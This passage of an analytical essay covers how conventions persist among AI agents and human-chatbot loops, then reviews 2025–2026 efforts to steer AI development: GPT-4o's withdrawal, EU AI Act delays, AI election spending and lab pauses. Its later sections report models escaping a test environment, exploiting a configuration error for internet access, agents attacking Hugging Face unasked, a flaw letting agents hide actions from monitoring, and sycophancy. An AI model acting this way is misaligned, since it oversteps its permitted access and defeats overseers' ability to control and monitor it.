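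Uncertainty can slow this kind of decay. Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, introduced particular solutions to a task and passed them down chains of people. When people believed they couldn't predict what a new solution would earn, the original solutions lasted through several replacements of members. When people knew that their reward depended directly on their solution, they experimented, and the original solution soon faded. The actual rewards were the same in both cases. Bank officers may wait years to learn whether a loan was good, so they are more like the people in the uncertain chains and might keep to the practices they inherited. In another experiment, *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, members' own preferences explain the persistence, because ineffective practices survived when individuals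 found them appealing.

Researchers could easily run the Jacobs and Campbell experiment on AI agents by replacing the members of a settled group one at a time, or by changing their instructions. Such experiments are hard to find, but the naming-game figures can be used to predict the result. Suppose a new Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory joins a group that uses M. It would choose M about half the time in its first interaction and, given how these agents react to one match or one failure, about 97% of the time in its second. Replacing the agents one by one should therefore leave the convention in place. The agents in the naming-game experiment remember only their last five interactions, so the convention was already surviving a complete turnover of memories.

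Replacing the agents with copies of the same model is an easy test, though. A bank that changes vendors gets a different model, which may be biased toward a different letter. Ashery and colleagues left groups of mixed models for future work.

Groups of AI agents appear less rigid outside the laboratory, in studies of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) followed communities of agents there for 18 weeks. In some of them, the members' language became more alike, but agents that stayed for most of the period generally did not grow more similar to one another. The communities changed mainly because the set of active agents changed, which resembles selection among firms more than a group teaching its newcomers. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that phrases kept entering and leaving use on Moltbook at a steady rate instead of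 settling into shared wording. These results don't rule out lasting norms, because a community could keep a rule while changing how it talks.

### People and a chatbot that learns from them

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a group made up of people and the language model they consult. In their mathematical model, everyone tries to estimate the same unknown quantity, and each person repeatedly takes measurements that contain random errors. At every step, people tell the AI what they believe and how confident they are, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to all of them. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier, so they count the same evidence again at each step.

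Let *N* be the number of participants, including the AI. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by λ₁ before adding it to its own, and each person multiplies the AI's confidence by λ₂. If the people's confidence adds up to *C*, it contributes λ₁*C* to the AI's confidence, which then contributes λ₂λ₁*C* to the confidence of each of the *N* − 1 people. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the original confidence by

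(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

Qiu and colleagues multiply the number of people by the weight they give the AI's confidence and the weight it gives theirs. If the product is greater than 1, old opinions return stronger after each trip from the people to the AI and back, and new measurements can't keep up. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of converging on the truth, and that it is certain to converge if the product is 1 or less. At 1.1, an early opinion has about 117 times its original weight after 50 trips. A hundred people would reach the threshold even if they and the AI discounted each other's confidence to a tenth, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

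The low threshold depends on the AI adding up everyone's confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/100, and the product would equal λ₂. The group would then find the truth as long as people didn't trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking, or knowledge an AI acquires independently of its users, would also work against lock-in.

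Nobody in this model wants a false belief, and the AI never resists anything. But the equations imply that switching off the AI would fully correct false beliefs, because each person keeps a private record of their own measurements. If everyone stopped listening to the AI, λ₂ would be zero, and at the next step each person's belief would return to the average of that record. Real people seldom remember which of their opinions came from their own experience, and they may have stopped collecting evidence, so correction would be slower for them.

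Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents and an "authority", all running on a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit forum on four subjects, such as whether falling populations are good for future generations. In each round, the authority read all the opinions and issued a summary, and the agents revised their views after consulting it. On all four subjects, the agents began with differing views and ended up close together near one end of the scale. Some convergence was to be expected, because the researchers told the agents to treat the authority as an expert and specified how much to trust it. The agents also received no new evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a belief is locked in only if people find it hard to take in evidence against it, and they leave testing this to future work.

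Qiu and colleagues took their data on real users from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in the users' own messages were, concentrating on morals, politics and religion. If chatbots learn from people and reinforce what they learn, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward when a version trained on newer human data arrives.

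Qiu and colleagues found that the trend on their main measure turned downward at all three version changes they could examine. The rest of the evidence is mixed. Over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other influences, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They aren't certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. Variety is also an indirect measure, because people may ask a chatbot about fewer subjects without believing anything more firmly.

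### Owners, laws and stakes

The agents can't exchange their points in the naming game for anything. No agent owns anything that would lose value if the group moved from M to Q, no law requires a particular letter, and no authority can order a change. Centola's subjects earned money, but once others used the new name, it earned them as much as the old one. The boys watching the light had even less reason to care. So vested interests, regulatory capture and deadlocked votes can't arise in these experiments.

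Because the payoffs are equal, the naming game also can't show whether a group would keep a convention that all its members would rather leave. A calculation, not an experiment, with slightly different rules shows how it might. Suppose a match on Q earns 200 points, a match on M earns 100, and a mismatch loses 50. Let *s* be the share of partners that an agent expects to use Q. Choosing Q earns 250*s* − 50 points on average, and choosing M earns 100 − 150*s*, so Q is the better choice only if *s* is above 37.5%. A group that has settled on M could therefore stay there, although every member would earn twice as much if they all switched to Q.

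A single operator who controlled all the agents could solve the problem in one round by writing "use Q" into every agent's instructions. If each agent had a different owner, the owners would face the same calculation as the agents, even though every agent would switch as soon as its owner asked. This problem is milder than the one Critch's boards face, because here nobody gains by returning to M once the others have switched to Q.

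Rewarding some owners for keeping M would add a vested interest. If six of 24 owners received an extra 1,000 points for every match on M, their agents would do better with M until about 82% of their partners used Q. The other 18 agents make up only 78% of the partners any of the six can meet, so the six would keep using M even after all the others had switched to Q. A researcher could run this version with real models, have an authority order the change to Q, and compare the group's response with how each agent responds when it receives the same order alone.

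## Attempts to change AI's course in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, companies, legislatures and voters tried several times to change how firms build and use AI. Five of these attempts met resistance or stalled. In three, we can name people who opposed the change. In the other two, most of the companies involved said they wanted the change but would not make it alone.

### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, the model many people had been talking to in ChatGPT, without notice. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that the older models disappeared from each customer's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived there. Many users protested. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, they missed the old model's supportive and sometimes flattering style. Some complained that the change had disrupted their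 work, and others said they had cancelled their subscriptions. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

It is debatable whether the withdrawal was a correction. Altman maintained that GPT-5 was better in every respect, which makes the withdrawal sound like an ordinary product change. But critics had called one version of GPT-4o nearly sycophantic, and replacing a flattering model with a cooler one may correct a fault whatever the company's motive. Not all of the anger was about GPT-4o. In a post that Willison reproduced, Altman explained that the software that picks a version of GPT-5 for each question had broken on the first day, making the new model seem much less capable than it was.

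OpenAI tried again in January 2026, when it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was retiring the model because it had used the complaints to make later models warmer and easier to customise, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure was low partly because Altman had restored the model only for paying users. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It kept the model available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

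Users openly resisted the model's withdrawal because they liked it or relied on it. The protest would have continued without any one of them. A different chief executive might have ignored it in August, as OpenAI did in February. The protest delayed the withdrawal by about six months and changed the models that came next, though some would say the company was listening to its customers.

GPT-4o did nothing to prevent its own withdrawal, but people had grown fond of it because of its manner. Developers who keep whichever version customers like best may unintentionally select for models that inspire this fondness, much as the farmers in Boudry's example unintentionally changed their crops.

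### Europe's postponed rules

The lending country's law has a real counterpart in the European Union's AI Act, which classifies credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI. The Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems and be able to overrule them. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

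Many of those who asked for a delay did so in public. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, wrote to the European Commission to request a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had already called for one, and Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, followed in September. The Commission at first refused, but in November it proposed a delay, saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Civil-society groups objected that the Commission was weakening people's protection.

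The industry asked for a delay and got one, but under Carpenter and Moss's test that is not enough to show regulatory capture. The companies' campaign may have made little difference, since the standards would have been late without it. The delay also may not have harmed the public, because a regulator that enforces duties before anyone has settled how to meet them may get a lot of paperwork and little oversight.

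No single company's signature seems to have been essential. Standards delivered on time would probably have made more difference than a change in any one person, because the Commission would have lost its main argument.

The AI Act was already law, and postponing part of it required the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Without that agreement, the duties would have applied in August 2026, but enough legislators voted for the delay. Tsebelis's veto players don't explain this outcome, because a veto would have kept the duties on schedule.

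The Omnibus may itself count as a correction, since the people entitled to change the law judged that it was going wrong. For now, though, its effect on lending is the same as if someone had blocked the original law. If the standards are ready in 2027 and legislators postpone the duties again, that delay will be much harder to explain as a practical adjustment.

### AI money in the American elections

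In the United States, much of the fight is over state laws. New York's RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois has passed its own law, SB 315. Many AI companies would prefer a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. OpenAI has argued that AI at about today's level should not face a "50-state patchwork". Some Republicans tried to add a ban on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban in July 2025.

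The industry's campaign money went mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. By its own count, it raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Its biggest named donors were OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, who gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

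A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Its backers include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, so AI money paid for much of the campaigning on both sides. The table's figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of the races Leading the Future had entered were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
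|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, against 59% for Public First, but this is weak evidence of its influence because many of its candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway. It did less well in close races. It and a linked committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the estimate, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost.

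Voters' anger at AI probably helped Democrats win control of Congress in 2026. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. But Democrats did well across the country, so AI's own effect is hard to separate. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, but that figure doesn't show how many of them chose a candidate for that reason.

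In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes how the networks changed tactics before election day in response to the public backlash. According to his analysis, as reported by HR NEWS, the two largest networks put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Primaries have fewer voters and attract less attention, so the same money has more influence there. The change in tactics also fits Peltzman's model, in which an industry gets less of what it wants as the public becomes angrier.

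Leading the Future's best-known victory was helping to defeat Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, in a June 2026 congressional primary in Manhattan. His defeat did not repeal the act. Money alone can't explain the result, because Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores.

It might still discourage other legislators from writing similar bills. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told *Wired* that this was the network's aim. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, she accused it of trying to intimidate lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety. A count of defeated bills will omit any that legislators abandoned out of fear. Airline regulation before the 1970s likewise had few defeated challenges to count, because hardly anyone challenged it. However, Scott Wiener and Manny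 Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado respectively, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

This case has the most easily identifiable opponents of the five, and they are few, as Olson's theory would predict. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans' at $50 million. Most of this went to Republicans, and the donors may have had many reasons besides AI. With so few large donors, losing any one would weaken the operation. In September, Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future's network another $25 million, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Daily Caller News Foundation. But other companies and investors have the same interests and could replace a donor who left. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028,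 according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without anyone outside the company having to campaign against it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company had promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up with them. The promise committed Anthropic in advance to a correction, even if stopping looked expensive when the time came.

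Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that promise, so Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. It argued that if others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its place in safety research.

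Critch's boards face the same problem when each wants more meetings with its automated chief executive but none will slow down alone. In this case, though, one company made the decision and published its reasons, and replacing its chief executive could have kept the pledge in place. The competitive pressure would have remained, and the new chief executive might have made the same decision a year later.

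Anthropic has an interest in believing its own argument for dropping the pledge, and a company that wanted to keep selling its products could give the same explanation. The argument is still reasonable if rivals would carry on, but its strength depends on how much a company would lose by pausing. Anthropic's conduct later in the year provides some evidence about that.

### The calls to slow down

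In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the risk that AI might soon speed up its own development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a joint slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down. They pointed out that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

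Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
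2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump opposed new restrictions. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the companies could in theory slow down whenever they like, but that competition, profit and Trump's opposition hinder a joint slowdown.

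Rough arithmetic shows why a company might hesitate to stop. Amodei has said that the American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and stops for six weeks. If nobody else stops, it loses about half its lead. If all the American companies stop for six weeks, their order stays the same, but their lead over China shrinks by between an eighth and a quarter. An agreement among American companies would therefore prevent most of the losses to one another but not those to foreign competitors, which is why Amodei's plan has a third step.

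Those who refused included Meta's chief executive and the president, and the president's refusal matters more. If Meta had a chief executive who favoured a slowdown, the other companies would have one less rival to worry about, but they would still need a way to check on one another. As Amodei acknowledges, some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support, and a president who supported an agreement could remove that obstacle. So this isn't a clear case of a robust agent-agnostic process, although competition would still push companies towards speed whoever was president.

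Some of the plan has gone ahead. At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). None of these measures limits how fast any company may improve its models.

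The second essay called for a law to do that. Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants regulators to be able to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he also proposes a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days to prevent a model from building its own successor without human involvement. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model for research on making later models more capable.

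OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, at about the same time. It calls for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and for shared standards so that more careful companies would not be at a competitive disadvantage. It suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. As a first step, OpenAI published its own models' progress on this measure. The proposal does not name anyone who would enforce the limits.

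Only 79 days passed between Amodei's first essay and his second. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act about three years after Senator Kennedy's hearings on the airlines, and that reform concerned one industry in one country. The lack of a binding agreement by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence of lasting resistance. But with AI, reformers may not have three years. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

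### Pauses that one company could make alone

Some corrections succeeded in the same months. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from a closed test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again.

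According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found several previously unknown weaknesses. The company repaired these and restricted internet access, then resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the pause had lasted eleven days. At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers.

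Anthropic followed in November by delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. The company also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and alignment. Anthropic slowed down even though its rivals had not agreed to do the same, which complicates its reason for dropping its pledge. It doesn't refute that reason, because the new policy leaves room for a pause when Anthropic is ahead, and many observers thought it was.

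In each of these cases, the company that wanted the correction owned the models and could stop the work itself, unlike a parliament that has to give orders to banks. The pauses were also short, and a company may accept losing eleven days when it would not accept losing a year.

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had used it, so no customers had built their work around it or grown attached to it. GPT-4o had been available for more than a year when OpenAI first withdrew it. These are only two models, and OpenAI had different reasons for each decision, but the comparison suggests that a company can correct a system most easily before anyone depends on it.

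These incidents also show that not all AI systems in 2026 were corrigible. OpenAI's agents got around limits people had set for them, and that behaviour was part of what the company was correcting. The pauses succeeded anyway because the company still controlled the computers its models ran on. Anyone who studies a failed reform from these years has to consider whether the AI contributed to the failure, a possibility the lending country's inhabitants could rule out.

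### Whether the companies mean what they say

Public statements do not show whether the companies sincerely wish to slow down. If they do, their calls to slow down resemble a stalled vote, in which most people want a change but their procedures fail to produce it. Otherwise, the companies are vested interests that prefer not to admit it.

Critics have given several reasons to doubt the companies' calls for a slower pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his call. The leading company has the most to gain from rules that preserve the current ranking. OpenAI also asked for the means to slow down, but the same blog post listed building an automated AI researcher among its main goals, which The Decoder found somewhat awkward. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the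 Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build more powerful AI itself, whatever good example it sets on safety.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence than a statement because delaying could hurt the company. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training begins. Anthropic also decides when its own safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for the share sale. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay probably happened, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

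Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some of the rise may have come from funds that track a major share index, which had to buy the stock that day. Still, a company that can slow down for six weeks without alarming its shareholders has a weaker case for saying that competition prevents it from slowing down.

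The outside evaluators Amodei proposes could settle some of these questions if companies gave them enough access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they reported in October. An evaluator inside Anthropic could at least confirm in January whether the training run starts on the new date and whether the security work that was supposed to come before it is finished.
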